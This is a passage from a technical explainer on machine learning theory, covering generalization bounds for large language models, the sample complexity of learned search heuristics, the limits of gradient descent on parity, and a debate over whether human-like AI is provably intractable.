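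*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) introduced Chinchilla, a real language model of that size. Chinchilla outperformed several larger models, including one with 530 billion parameters, on a wide range of tasks. It was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, according to *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), which also gives a reported 15 trillion for Llama 3, a later model with 70 billion parameters. The bound requires about 7,000 times Chinchilla's data and almost 700 times Llama 3's. With only 1.4 trillion examples, *D*/*n* is about 70, which puts the upper limit on the error rate at 7,000%, even though an error rate can't exceed 100%. Theorists call such a bound *vacuous* because it allows an error no better than random guessing.

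Part of the excess comes from treating parameters as real numbers with unlimited digits. In the construction by Bartlett and colleagues, a network of this size stores about 150 labels in the binary digits of a single parameter, and the later layers read them out. A 16-bit parameter is too small to hold that many. Counting bits instead, as for the small network above, gives about 8 × 10^13 examples for 1% error, which is over a hundred times fewer than 10^16 but still more than 50 times as many as Chinchilla had.

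### The curse of dimensionality

All these figures measure the distance to the best member of the class, which may itself perform poorly. If the learner has to approach the best possible solution, the number of inputs also matters.

Suppose the task is to estimate a function of *d* inputs, each between 0 and 1, from *n* noisy examples, and that the function's output changes at most in proportion to the change in its inputs. A simple learner divides the input space into cells of width *h* and averages the examples in each cell. The function varies by about *h* within a cell, which contributes about *h*² to the squared error. Each cell holds about *nh*^*d* examples, so the noise contributes about 1/(*nh*^*d*). Widening the cells increases the first contribution and reduces the second, and their sum is roughly smallest when they are equal, at *h* = *n*^(−1/(2+*d*)). The squared error is then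 about *n*^(−2/(2+*d*)).

More generally, let *s* measure how smooth the function is, with *s* = 1 for the case just described and higher values for functions with more derivatives. The best worst-case rate is

*n*^(−2*s*/(2*s*+*d*)).

With *s* = 1, halving the squared error takes 64 times as much data for 10 inputs and about 2 × 10^15 times as much for 100. This rapid growth with the number of inputs is called the *curse of dimensionality*. Greater smoothness offsets it. With 100 inputs and *s* = 50, halving the error takes only four times as much data, but few real tasks are likely to be that smooth. Drews and Kohler proved a rate for gradient descent that is essentially the case *s* = 1/2.

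The required size of the network can also grow very quickly as the allowed error shrinks. In a construction by Dmitry Yarotsky that Bartlett and colleagues cite, the number of parameters grows roughly as (1/error)^(*d*/*s*). With 100 inputs (*d* = 100) and *s* = 1, halving the error multiplies the number of parameters by about 10^30.

Networks nevertheless learn from images with thousands of pixels. One explanation is that the inputs do not vary freely. If photographs of a face differ only in the angle of the head, the direction of the light and a few other factors, they lie on a surface with perhaps five dimensions inside the space of all possible images. A learner that adapts to this surface gets the rate for *d* = 5, so halving the error takes about 11 times as much data, however many pixels there are. The provider still cannot calculate how much data it needs, because nobody knows in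 advance how many dimensions real mail effectively has, and a guess for *d* that is off by one changes the exponent.

### Networks that can fit anything

The bound describes only the worst case, so Chinchilla's success with fewer examples than the bound requires does not by itself refute it. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) showed more precisely what goes wrong. In its experiment, networks were trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories. One network had 1.65 million parameters, far more than the number of training images. It classified every training image correctly and, without any of the usual methods for preventing overfitting, also classified 86% of new images correctly.

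They then replaced all the training labels with random ones and trained the same network in the same way. It again reached 100% on the training images, but scored 10% on new ones, which is chance. The hypothesis class, the number of examples and the training procedure were identical in both runs. Any guarantee that depends only on these must also hold for the second run, so it can't establish better than chance accuracy in the first. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, a network fitted 95% of about a million random labels from 1,000 categories.

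Adding parameters does not always increase the need for data. In *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) fit polynomials to noisy points. As they add terms, the error on new points first falls, then rises to a peak where the number of terms equals the number of points, then falls again. This pattern is known as *double descent*. Past the peak, many polynomials pass through every point, and gradient descent favours those that rely mainly on low powers and use the higher ones sparingly to absorb the noise.

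This suggests applying the bound only to the solutions that training reaches. Researchers tried to do so with measures such as how far the parameters move from their starting values. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested several of these bounds on networks that recognised handwritten digits. As the number of training examples *n* grew, the error on new digits fell roughly as *n*^(−0.43), but the bounds rose at least as fast as *n*^0.68, so more data made the guarantee worse. The mismatch was severe when training adjusted the parameters after every example and milder when it used larger batches.

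They also proved that, for some tasks, no refinement of this kind can work. In their simplest case, a few coordinates of each input determine its label and a great many others are noise. Gradient descent gives the right weight to the informative coordinates but also adds a little of each training example's noise to the weights. On new inputs, the effects of this added noise nearly cancel, so the error is tiny. But if the noise in each training example is reversed and the label is kept, these effects all favor the wrong label, and the classifier gets every one of the altered examples wrong.

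The reversed set is exactly as likely to be drawn as the original. A uniform convergence bound has to hold for nearly all samples and all classifiers that training might produce, so it must allow for this mismatch and cannot fall much below 100%, even though every one of these classifiers has an error near zero. Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a trained ReLU network that had to separate two spheres of slightly different size. Their result applies to two-sided bounds, which also limit how much *worse* a classifier may look on a sample than it really is. Existing techniques produce two-sided bounds. The result leaves open whether such bounds could work for networks trained with an explicit penalty on large weights.

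### Bounds from compressed models

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, replies that the puzzle comes from using the wrong part of the old theory. The VC dimension charges a learner for every solution it could output. An equally old approach charges it only for the one it does output. Before seeing any data, give each possible model *h* a weight *P*(*h*), with the weights adding up to at most 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the class satisfies

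*R*(*h*) ≤ *R*_train(*h*) + Δ × √[(ln(1/*P*(*h*)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*],

where *R*_train is its error on the training examples and Δ is the range of the loss (1 for an error rate). With equal weights this reduces to the ordinary bound for a finite class. If instead the weight halves with every additional bit needed to describe the model, ln(1/*P*) is roughly 0.7 times the size of the compressed model in bits. A huge network that compresses into a small file then gets a strong guarantee. A network that has memorised random labels can't, because the file has to contain them.

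Sterkenburg and colleagues dispute that this kind of simplicity explains why networks succeed. The length of a description depends on the coding scheme, and they know of no theorem that links an individual model's simplicity, as such, to low error on new cases. The inequality above is consistent with their point, since it holds for any weights fixed in advance, even ones that favour complicated models. It works because only a few models can have large weights. So it can give a low error bound for a network that fits the data and compresses well, but it doesn't explain why training finds one.

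Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, produced the first guarantees that a large language model will predict new text better than random guessing. They counted each document as one example, because the words within a document are not independent. There were fewer documents than parameters, so they had to restrict training to a small set of adjustable numbers. The models with the best guarantees wrote ungrammatical text.

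The next step was to count tokens instead. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, found a way to do this without assuming that tokens are independent. They applied it to LLaMA2, a family of models in practical use, after compressing each parameter to 2 bits. On a data set of 1.2 trillion tokens, they guaranteed that the version with 7 billion parameters picks the wrong next token at most 47.5% of the time. The limit for the version with 70 billion parameters was 58.3%, while random guessing is wrong 99.99% of the time. The larger model has the weaker guarantee because its parameters take up about 140 billion bits, which adds roughly 20 percentage points to the bound, compared with about 6 for the smaller model.

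*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) tightened the method for models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. In a typical case, the training loss is around 2 per token, and the bound guarantees that the loss on new tokens is at most 1.8 higher. The total of about 3.8 is well below the 11 that comes from guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens, so the bound is far from vacuous. It is still loose, because the gap researchers observe in language models is usually tiny. Finzi and colleagues also found that the information a model absorbs grows more slowly than its training data, which would make the guarantee stronger for larger models.

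These guarantees apply only to the compressed model, slightly adjusted where its loss could otherwise be infinite, and not to the original. The token-based guarantees are also limited to contexts that occur in the data used to compute the bound. They bound the average loss over fresh draws of the next token after each of those contexts, but not the loss on new contexts. Lotfi and colleagues argue that this average is still informative, because many contexts allow a wide choice of next words and because it closely tracks the performance of GPT-2 models on other tasks.

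Nor can a developer use these bounds to decide how much data to collect. Wilson's recipe is to train the model, measure its training loss and the size of the stored file, and insert both into the formula. Neither number is available before training. Shrinking the 20-point term for the large LLaMA2 model to one point would take about 5 × 10^14 tokens, or 400 times the data set. But that figure assumes that the file stays the same size, and the extra data would only bring the guaranteed error close to the training error. If the training error is far above the lowest achievable error, the solution can be poor even when the guarantee is excellent. Finzi and colleagues extrapolate their bound to larger models, but they assume that the loss keeps following the curve that developers have measured so far.

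## Learned search heuristics, where the data needed can be bounded

In an older sense of the word, a *heuristic* is a rule that guides a search for a route, a timetable or a plan. Researchers used to write these rules by hand and now often tune or learn them from sample problems. Theorists can bound the number of sample problems needed because learning changes only one part of a well-understood search procedure. Many of these bounds hold however the rule is chosen, including by a learning heuristic such as gradient descent.

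### A\* on a small map

*A\** is a standard search algorithm. Suppose it has to find the shortest of two routes to a town. One goes through Ashby, which is 4 km by road from the start and 7 km from the town, and the other goes through Barton, which is 5 km from the start and 4 km from the town. The program looks up the roads out of a place only when it examines that place, but its heuristic estimates the remaining distance as the straight-line distance to the town, which is 6 km from Ashby and 3 km from Barton.

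A\* adds the distance travelled to the estimate, which gives 10 km for Ashby and 8 km for Barton. It examines the place with the lowest total first, so it starts with Barton and finds a route of 9 km. Any route through Ashby would be at least 10 km long, so A\* stops without examining Ashby.

This reasoning is valid because a straight line is never longer than the road. A heuristic that never overestimates is called *admissible*, and A\* always finds a shortest route when its heuristic is admissible. If a learned heuristic instead estimates 7 km for Barton, where the true distance is 4 km, Barton's total rises to 12 km, so A\* tries Ashby first and returns an 11 km route instead of the 9 km route through Barton. Estimating zero everywhere would also be admissible, but A\* would then examine every place closer to the start than the town is.

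*Greedy best-first search* compares only the estimates and ignores the distance travelled. With the straight-line estimates, it would choose Barton even if the road there were 50 km long.

### From jumps in performance to a number of examples

*How Much Data Is Sufficient to Learn High-Performing Algorithms?* (Balcan, DeBlasio and colleagues, 2024) builds on a framework by Gupta and Roughgarden called *data-driven algorithm design*. Each training example is a whole problem, such as one trip by a delivery driver, drawn from an unknown distribution. Someone picks the parameter settings that make the algorithm perform best on a sample of trips. The sample has to be large enough that average performance on it is close to the average on future trips.

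Suppose A\* multiplies the straight-line estimate by a weight ρ before adding it to the distance travelled. A higher weight often makes the search faster but can lead to longer routes. A tiny change in ρ can reverse the order in which A\* examines two places and so change the whole search. Between such reversals the search stays the same, so on any one trip, a graph of performance against ρ is a series of flat steps.

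The VC dimension applies to yes-or-no answers, but performance is a number. Choosing a target for each trip turns that number into a yes-or-no answer, which is whether performance reaches the target. The *pseudo-dimension* is the size of the largest set of trips for which, with suitable targets, the available settings produce every possible pattern of hits and misses.

If there are at most *B* jumps on each trip, there are at most *BN* on *N* trips. They divide the values of ρ into at most *BN* + 1 intervals, and all values within an interval give the same pattern. The settings can produce all 2^*N* patterns only if

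2^*N* ≤ *BN* + 1.

On a map with 100 junctions, where all distances are whole kilometres and no route is longer than 1,000 km, A\* compares at most 100,000 combinations of a junction and a distance travelled to it. These form at most about 5 billion pairs. Each pair changes order at no more than one value of ρ, so *B* is at most 5 billion (exact ties aside). The inequality holds for *N* = 37 but not for 38, so the pseudo-dimension is at most 37, despite the billions of possible jumps.

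Apart from a constant factor, the number of trips that is enough is

(*H*/ε)² × (*P* + ln(1/δ)),

where *P* is the pseudo-dimension, *H* the range of the performance measure, ε the margin of error and δ the failure probability. Let performance be the number of junctions that A\* examines, with a cut-off at 100. For a margin of 5 junctions and a 1% chance of failure, the formula gives 400 × (37 + 4.6), or about 17,000 trips. The constant could raise this several times. With such a sample, the weight that did best on it is within 10 junctions of the best possible weight, because each of the two averages may be off by 5.

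With several parameters, the jumps lie along boundaries that divide the space of settings into regions. The main theorem of Balcan and colleagues shows that the pseudo-dimension grows with the logarithm of the number of boundaries per problem, and also depends on how complicated the boundaries are and how performance varies within a region. The theorem covers, for example, DNA sequence alignment programs, whose parameters set the penalties for mismatches and gaps. In the worst case, no bound of this kind can be better by more than logarithmic factors.

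### A separate estimate for every place

Learning a heuristic usually involves choosing far more than a single weight. *Sample Complexity of Learning Heuristic Functions for Greedy-Best-First and A\* Search* (Sakaue and Oki, 2022) considers a learner that chooses a separate estimate for each of *n* places. Greedy search uses only the order of these estimates, and there are *n*! possible orders. The learner can therefore produce every pattern on *N* trips only if 2^*N* ≤ *n*!, so for 100 places the pseudo-dimension is at most 524. The paper also constructs *n* − 4 problems on which every pattern is possible, so for 100 places the pseudo-dimension is at least 96.

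For 524 places, the formula gives about 210,000 trips instead of 17,000, and for a million places it gives about 7 billion. The bound for A\* is higher, growing as *n*² log *n*, because the distances travelled also affect the order in which it explores places. It falls to *n* log *n* if distances are whole numbers of limited size. The main analysis also assumes that every trip has the same destination, although roads and starting points may vary.

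Futuhi and Sturtevant (2025), in *Learning Admissible Heuristics for A\**, studied heuristics that should never overestimate. They proved that the route A\* returns is longer than a shortest route by at most the largest overestimate along that shortest route, provided that A\* may re-examine a place after finding a shorter way to it. In the example, the estimate for Barton was 3 km too high and the route was 2 km too long.

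They also reduced the bound on the data needed by learning from a simplified problem. A Rubik's Cube has 4.3 × 10^19 positions, but its eight corners have only 88 million arrangements. Solving the corners alone never takes more moves than solving the whole cube, so a table of the move counts for the corners, called a *pattern database*, is an admissible heuristic. For a network trained on such a table, the pseudo-dimension grows in proportion to the number of table entries rather than the number of cube positions.

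Even so, with a margin of 5% of the range and a constant of 1, the formula would require 35 billion training problems. That is 400 times the number of entries in the table, so it would be easier to compute the table. Futuhi and Sturtevant's other bounds depend mainly on the size of the network, and one of them is the first to cover goals that change from problem to problem.

The experiments compressed the 44-megabyte corner table into a 1.9-megabyte network. Training with a loss that penalises overestimates reduced them to about 3 in 10 million entries, compared with 2 in 1,000 for the usual loss. That left about 26 overestimates in the whole table, enough to remove the guarantee of a shortest solution. The network's average estimate was 8.76 moves, the same as the table's. A conventionally compressed table of similar size averaged only 6.84 but never overestimated. Training used the entire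 table, so the results are evidence that networks can compress a heuristic, but not that they can learn one from a small sample.

### What a large enough sample cannot provide

These theorems limit the estimation error, the part of the shortfall that comes from having too small a sample. The family may still contain no good heuristic. If a river with a single bridge makes straight-line distances misleading, every weight may perform badly, and a sample of 17,000 trips will only provide a reliable estimate of how badly each one performs.

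The bounds also don't guarantee that anyone can compute the best member of the family. With one weight, a program can test one value from each interval between jumps. But with a separate estimate for each of 100 places, greedy search has about 10^158 possible orders. A few hundred thousand trips are enough to compare any of these orders fairly, but no computer can try them all, and a faster method may miss the best one.

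### Why accurate heuristics may need enormous networks

Many practical search problems are *NP-hard*, including the travelling-salesman problem of finding the shortest tour of a set of cities. No known method solves these problems in time limited by a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube.

Pendurkar, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *The (Un)Scalability of Informed Heuristic Function Estimation in NP-Hard Search Problems*, argue that a learned heuristic can't remove this difficulty without a very large network. If A\* knew the exact remaining cost from every position, it could follow a best path without detours. When all costs are whole numbers, estimates with an error below one half are just as good, because rounding makes them exact. If the network needed for such estimates grew only as a fixed power of the problem's size, A\* could solve the problem quickly, and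 circuits whose size also grew only as a fixed power could solve thousands of other hard problems. Most theorists believe that such circuits don't exist. If they are right, the network has to grow faster than any fixed power, and a network that is too small will have approximation error that more data can't reduce.

Using somewhat rougher estimates doesn't solve the problem in general. The paper cites a proof by Helmert and Röger that in several common planning problems A\* must examine exponentially many positions even if every estimate is off by only a small constant. But it also cites DeepCubeA, a program that solves Rubik's Cube with an imprecise learned heuristic and examines fewer positions than earlier specialised heuristics required. The proof is about how the search grows with problem size when estimates are nearly perfect, so a learned heuristic can still save a lot of work at one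 size, or find solutions that are slightly worse than the best.

The experiments measured the size of the smallest network that could fit a fixed number of examples as the puzzles grew. In one puzzle, the player sorts a stack of pancakes by size by repeatedly flipping over its top part. With 3,000 examples, the required network grew steeply up to seven pancakes and then shrank, while the error on new stacks kept rising. *The (Un)Scalability of Heuristic Approximators for NP-Hard Search Problems*, an earlier paper by Pendurkar, Huang and colleagues (2022), reports that with 800,000 examples and a looser standard of fit, the required network stopped growing at about 12 pancakes. For the travelling-salesman problem, it stopped growing at about seven cities.

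Pendurkar and colleagues conclude that the networks had begun to memorise examples instead of finding a pattern. But twelve pancakes can be stacked in 479 million orders, and 800,000 examples cover less than 0.2% of them. Because the puzzles grew while the amount of data stayed the same, the experiments can't show whether more examples would have revealed a pattern. The 2023 paper warns against reading the experiments as support for the theorem.

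### Simple baselines

Learned heuristics may also add little to the classical methods they build on. Nath and Kuhnle (2023), in *Unveiling the Limits of Learned Local Search Heuristics*, tested this on Max-Cut, the NP-hard problem of splitting a network's points into two groups so that the links between the groups have the greatest total weight. Tabu Search, a simple classical method, repeatedly switches the group of whichever point improves the split most, or harms it least, and cannot switch that point back for a set number of steps.

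ECO-DQN, a leading learned method, chooses its moves with a neural network that processes seven facts about each point. Nath and Kuhnle replaced the network with linear regression and kept only two of the facts: the gain from moving a point and the time since its last move. They trained both methods on random graphs with 200 points. On graphs of the same type with 2,000 points, ECO-DQN reached 98.1% of the best known value and the simple version reached 97.7%. On graphs of a different type, ECO-DQN reached 86.4%, compared with 96.5% for the simple version and 94.9% for Tabu Search. Training ECO-DQN on small graphs of the second type raised its result to 94.5%, so the change in graph type caused much of its deficit.

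*A Benchmark for Maximum Cut* (2024) compared more methods and found that Tabu Search beat every learned heuristic it tested except ANYCSP. Comparisons with weak baselines had made learned heuristics look more useful than they were.

### Heuristics written by language models

In more recent systems, a language model writes the heuristic as a program. For each of eight types of planning problem, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, requested 25 candidates and kept the one that solved the most of 99 training tasks. The heuristics from the best language model tested solved 373 of 720 new tasks, compared with 243 for a standard heuristic in the same planner. In one of the eight types, rearranging stacks of blocks, the training tasks had up to 29 blocks and the test tasks up to 488.

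The theory of finite samples doesn't explain this success. Even if the training tasks were random draws, the earlier formula for finite classes would guarantee, with 95% probability, only that the chosen candidate's success rate is within 37 percentage points of the best candidate's. The guarantee also wouldn't apply to much larger tasks, which come from a different distribution. The language model saw only two of the 99 tasks, the smallest and the largest, along with a description of the problem type and sample heuristics for two other types. All 99 were then used to choose among the programs it wrote. Much of the knowledge needed to write them presumably came from the vast amount of text the model was trained on.

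*LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026) replaces the statistical guarantee with a proof. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, writes a heuristic and a proof that it is admissible, and a computer checks every step of the proof. In one type of problem, where a lift has to deliver passengers, everyone waiting must board and later leave, everyone aboard must leave, and the lift must move at least once for each other floor it needs to visit. With three people waiting, two aboard and four such floors, any plan takes at least 2 × 3 + 2 + 4 = 12 steps.

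The proof holds for every task that meets its stated assumptions, however large, so admissibility requires no sample. LeanPlan obtained such proofs for all 13 types of problem it tried. On 900 competition tasks, it found 281 optimal plans, while Scorpion, a leading planner, found 221. Training tasks still guide the choice of a heuristic that makes the search fast, but there is no comparable guarantee for speed, and LeanPlan left 619 of the 900 tasks unsolved.

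## Whether training finds the solution that the data determine

Gradient descent may fail to find a perfect solution even when the network can represent it and the examples determine it, just as no computer can try every ordering of 100 places on a map. In that case, the whole shortfall is optimisation error.

### A task that 44 examples determine

The standard example is *parity*. Each input is a row of 100 bits, each on or off with equal probability. The label depends on ten fixed positions, which are not given to the learner. It is "odd" if an odd number of those ten bits are on, and "even" otherwise.

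There are about 1.7 × 10^13 ways to choose ten positions out of 100. A wrong choice predicts the label correctly half the time, so each example eliminates about half of the remaining wrong choices. After 44 examples, about one wrong choice is left on average. After 54, the chance that any is left is about one in a thousand.

Linear algebra is much faster than testing every choice. Each position gets an unknown that is 1 if the position matters and 0 if it doesn't. Each example gives an equation, because its label determines whether the unknowns for the bits that are on add up to an odd or even number. Slightly more than 100 examples usually provide 100 independent equations. Gaussian elimination, which removes one unknown at a time, solves them in about a million steps.

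### Why the gradient contains so little information

Training can improve a spam filter little by little, because a filter that learns a single informative word already makes fewer mistakes. With parity, knowing only some of the positions doesn't improve accuracy. A network that has found nine of the ten positions is right whenever the tenth bit is off and wrong whenever it is on, so its accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing.

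In fact, any two different choices of positions agree on exactly half of all inputs. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, proved what follows for a set of *M* candidate rules with this property. At any setting of the network's parameters, the gradient varies from one candidate to another by at most

variance ≤ *G*²/*M*,

where *G* measures how strongly the network's output responds to its parameters. With 1.7 × 10^13 candidates, the part of the gradient that depends on the right answer is typically no larger than *G* divided by four million. The rest is the same whichever positions matter. Sampling noise in a gradient averaged over *m* examples is around *G*/√*m*, so as a rough guide it takes some 10^13 examples for the useful part to stand out. The bound applies to every architecture.

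An older version of the argument concerns learners that use *statistical queries*. Such a learner never sees individual examples and can only request averages, such as how often bit 3 matches the label, which it receives with a small error. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) states that finding *k* hidden positions among *n* bits takes a number of queries that grows as *n*^*k*, while the number of examples that determine the answer grows only as *k* log *n*. With 200 bits instead of 100, ten more examples would be enough to single out the ten hidden positions, but there would be 1,300 times as many candidate sets of positions.

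A gradient averaged over a large batch is essentially a statistical query, and enlarging the batch can make it less useful. In a small sample, two candidate rules agree on slightly more or less than half of the examples by chance, so the gradient contains a little information about the right answer. A larger sample averages this information away. In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, Kim and Suzuki (2024) proved limits on learning parity from a finite sample when a fixed share of the bits matters. These limits get stronger as the sample grows. With exponentially many examples, training on slightly inaccurate gradients can require an exponential number of steps.

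### What networks achieve on small cases

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tested the prediction on networks large enough to represent every possible parity rule. The hidden positions were a random subset of all the bits. As they increased the number of bits, accuracy after a fixed amount of training fell, and at around 30 bits the networks did no better than guessing in any reasonable time.

Barak and colleagues tried easier cases, with two to four hidden positions among 10, 20 or 30 bits. They used *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), which computes each step from a small batch of examples, and they drew new examples for every batch. With a suitable step size, each of their 15 main network designs solved every case within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of trials. The loss usually stayed flat for most of training and then dropped suddenly.

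During the flat period, the networks were gradually finding the hidden positions rather than searching at random. At the start, a neuron with equal weights responds to whether most of the bits are on. This majority has a tiny correlation with the parity of *k* − 1 bits and an even smaller one with the parity of *k* + 1 bits, so the gradient is slightly larger for the weights on the hidden positions. Training gradually amplifies this difference. The number of examples needed to detect the difference grows roughly as *n*^(*k*−1).

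Gradient descent can learn parity from enough fresh data, but the amount soon becomes impractical. Suppose it needs one step per candidate set of positions and takes a million steps a second. Finding ten positions among 100 would take about 200 days. If 50 of the 100 positions mattered, there would be 10^29 candidates and the search would take 3 × 10^15 years. Linear algebra would still need only slightly more than 100 examples.

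A lack of data is not always the obstacle here. Barak and colleagues also trained networks with repeated passes over fixed samples much smaller than *n*^*k*. Some of these networks first memorised the sample and only much later began to classify new inputs correctly, a delay that researchers call *grokking*.

Gaussian elimination fails if even a small share of the labels are wrong, because the false equations corrupt the solution. Theorists believe that every method then needs a number of steps that grows roughly as *n* raised to a power proportional to *k*, and some cryptographic schemes rely on this assumption. With noisy labels, therefore, most of the difficulty comes from the task rather than from gradient descent.

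### Networks built to imitate other learners

The limits above apply to gradients averaged over many examples. Training on one example at a time avoids them in principle, because each example can then change the parameters separately. In *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, Abbe and Sandon (2020) proved that this kind of training can match any efficient learner. If some algorithm can learn a task in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length, then some network of similarly bounded size reaches almost the same accuracy when SGD trains it on single examples.

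The designer chooses this network's initial weights, instead of drawing them at random, so that the training updates carry out the steps of the other algorithm. These weights do not depend on the hidden positions, so a single network can learn any parity rule by simulating Gaussian elimination. The result holds even with some noise in the gradients.

It fails for large batches. For noisy gradient descent on batches of *m* examples, Abbe and Sandon proved that

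error ≥ 1/2 − (*J*/σ) × (1/*m* + *C*)^(1/4),

where σ is the amount of noise added to the gradients, *J* is the total size of the gradients when the same network trains on random labels, and *C* is the average squared correlation between two randomly chosen candidate rules. For parity, *C* is about one divided by the number of candidates. If *m* is huge as well, the last factor is close to zero and the error stays near one half. If *m* is 1, the bound allows any error at all.

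Because of this theorem, nobody can prove that SGD fails on every network for a task that another efficient learner can solve. But the theorem gives little reason to expect SGD to succeed on ordinary networks. Its network succeeds because of how its designers built it, as does the enormous network for which Drews and Kohler proved convergence. Abbe and Sandon concede that there may be no practical reason to use their network instead of the original algorithm. They also conjecture that networks with ordinary random weights fail, even on single examples, when their initial outputs have a negligible correlation with the target.

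### Labels for the intermediate steps

A more practical remedy is to change what the examples contain. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained a network to take *k* small images, each showing a sloping line, and output whether the number of lines sloping one way was odd or even. One version trained only on the final answer, while another also received the direction of each line. The second version, trained for 2,500 steps, learned much faster than the first, trained for 20,000. As *k* grew, the first stopped making progress.

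Kim and Suzuki applied the same idea to *chain of thought*, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Earlier work had shown that such steps make parity learnable for recurrent networks. Kim and Suzuki proved a similar result for a simple transformer, the type of network behind current language models. With eight hidden positions, the training data includes the parity of each of four pairs, then of each half, and then the final answer.

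Each step now combines only two earlier values, and 100 bits form just 4,950 pairs. If "on" and "off" are written as −1 and 1, the parity of a pair is the product of its two values. Multiplying a step's label by the right two values always gives 1, while multiplying it by a wrong pair gives results that average nearly zero, so the gradient clearly distinguishes the right pair. Kim and Suzuki proved that a single training step is enough if the number of examples grows slightly faster than the square of the number of bits. Ignoring constants, that is somewhat over 10,000 examples for 100 bits.

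In the experiments, the inputs had 64 bits, of which 8, 16 or 32 mattered, and all versions of the model trained on 100,000 examples. With 32 relevant bits, the version trained only on final answers learned nothing, and replacing it with a deeper transformer did not help. The version that received the correct earlier values at each step solved the task. Another version had the same intermediate labels but had to build on its own earlier answers. Its mistakes accumulated, and its final answers never became better than guesses. It succeeded with an added check that blanked out later steps until the earlier ones produced informative values.

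The 100,000 final labels already determined the hidden positions, so the intermediate labels only put the answer in a form that gradient descent could use. But the setup made training easier, because the network had a built-in operation for combining two values and only had to learn which two to combine. Also, anyone who can label the steps of a parity task already knows which positions matter.

Ordinary text is less contrived, because people write out proofs and calculations for their own reasons. Kim and Suzuki also cite experiments in which language models learned difficult reasoning much better from feedback on each step than from feedback on the outcome alone. We don't know whether real tasks contain many parts as hard as parity. Barak and colleagues list this as an open question for language and programming.

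### A theorem about human-like behaviour

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make the far broader claim that learning to behave like a human from data is intractable, meaning that the resources it requires grow faster than any fixed power of the problem's size.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many examples of human behaviour as she likes. Each example pairs a situation, described by up to *n* bits, with something that a person did in it. The data contain no errors, she may use any learning method, present or future, and a suitable program of at most *K* bits exists. Her task, which they call *AI-by-Learning*, is to find a program whose behaviour is human-like slightly more often than chance. If there are two possible behaviours and one is human-like, 51% is enough. She doesn't have to succeed every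 time, as long as her chance of success is not negligible.

The proof compares this with a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. A source produces inputs with yes-or-no labels. Either some efficient program of limited size predicts every label, or no program of that size does noticeably better than guessing, and the puzzle is to determine which is true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that the puzzle is intractable.

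If Dr. Ingenia had an efficient learning method, anyone could use it to solve the puzzle efficiently. They would run the method on the source several times, test each resulting program on fresh examples and keep the best one. If that program beat chance, a perfect program would have to exist, and otherwise almost certainly none would. But the puzzle has no efficient solution, so the learning method can't exist. Like most results of this kind, this one depends on widely believed but unproven assumptions about computation.

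If a perfect program of at most *K* bits exists, the formula for finite classes gives a modest data requirement, roughly proportional to *K*. As with parity, the obstacle is the computation needed to find the program.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that deviates from human behaviour in exponentially many situations, however impressive it seems. They also reject building human-like cognition piece by piece, because an efficient way to make and join the pieces would also solve the whole problem efficiently.

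### Whether the proof applies to people

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that the proof uses no facts about human behaviour. To solve Perfect-vs-Chance, the learning method has to work on whatever source the puzzle supplies, so the theorem is about a method that can learn from every source an efficient process could generate. A method that learns only from human behaviour might fail on the puzzle's sources, and the proof would then reach no contradiction.

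Guerzhoy illustrates this by replacing human behaviour with ImageNet, a large image collection. The same proof would then show that learning to classify ImageNet is intractable, although networks have done so successfully since 2012. The substitution also works for telling dark images from bright ones, which is easy at any size. This second example answers the objection that ImageNet has a fixed size, while intractability concerns how the difficulty grows.

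A problem can be intractable in general but easy for inputs with the right structure. For example, linear algebra quickly solves parity without noise. Human behaviour has a lot of structure. Chess moves follow the rules, and photographs have regularities that convolutional networks use.

According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij considers it significant that the proof covers only sources that an efficient process can sample from. This condition excludes some artificial cases, and human behaviour meets it if cognition is an efficient computation. But sources very unlike human behaviour also meet it, such as the output of a cryptographic function designed to be unpredictable. The theorem shows that some source meeting the condition is hard to learn from, but it does not show that human behaviour is.

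One might try to repair the argument by pointing out that people can compute such functions with pen and paper, so some human behaviour is as hard to predict as the functions themselves. Guerzhoy replies that the data could then include the written working, which might make learning easier, as it does for parity. Without the working, some of these tasks become impossible for uninteresting reasons. For example, nobody can predict the output of a cipher if its secret key is missing from the data.

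The part of the theorem that still holds limits what data can guarantee. Under the standard assumptions, no efficient method can learn from every source that an efficient program could generate, even with perfect data and even when a short, perfect program exists. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) restates the theorem in roughly this form. Theorists have known since Valiant's 1984 work that some efficiently computable rules are not efficiently learnable. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved the opposite of the original conclusion, and agrees that there is no proof that human-level AI is inevitable.

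The evidence from language models also counts against the stronger conclusion. Van Rooij and colleagues infer that existing systems fail even the low standard in their theorem. But writing the next word is a human behaviour, and the bound that Lotfi and colleagues proved for a compressed LLaMA2 model is far better than random guessing. This shows that a system can beat chance by a wide margin on a large and varied sample of human behaviour, though it doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns growth in *n*.

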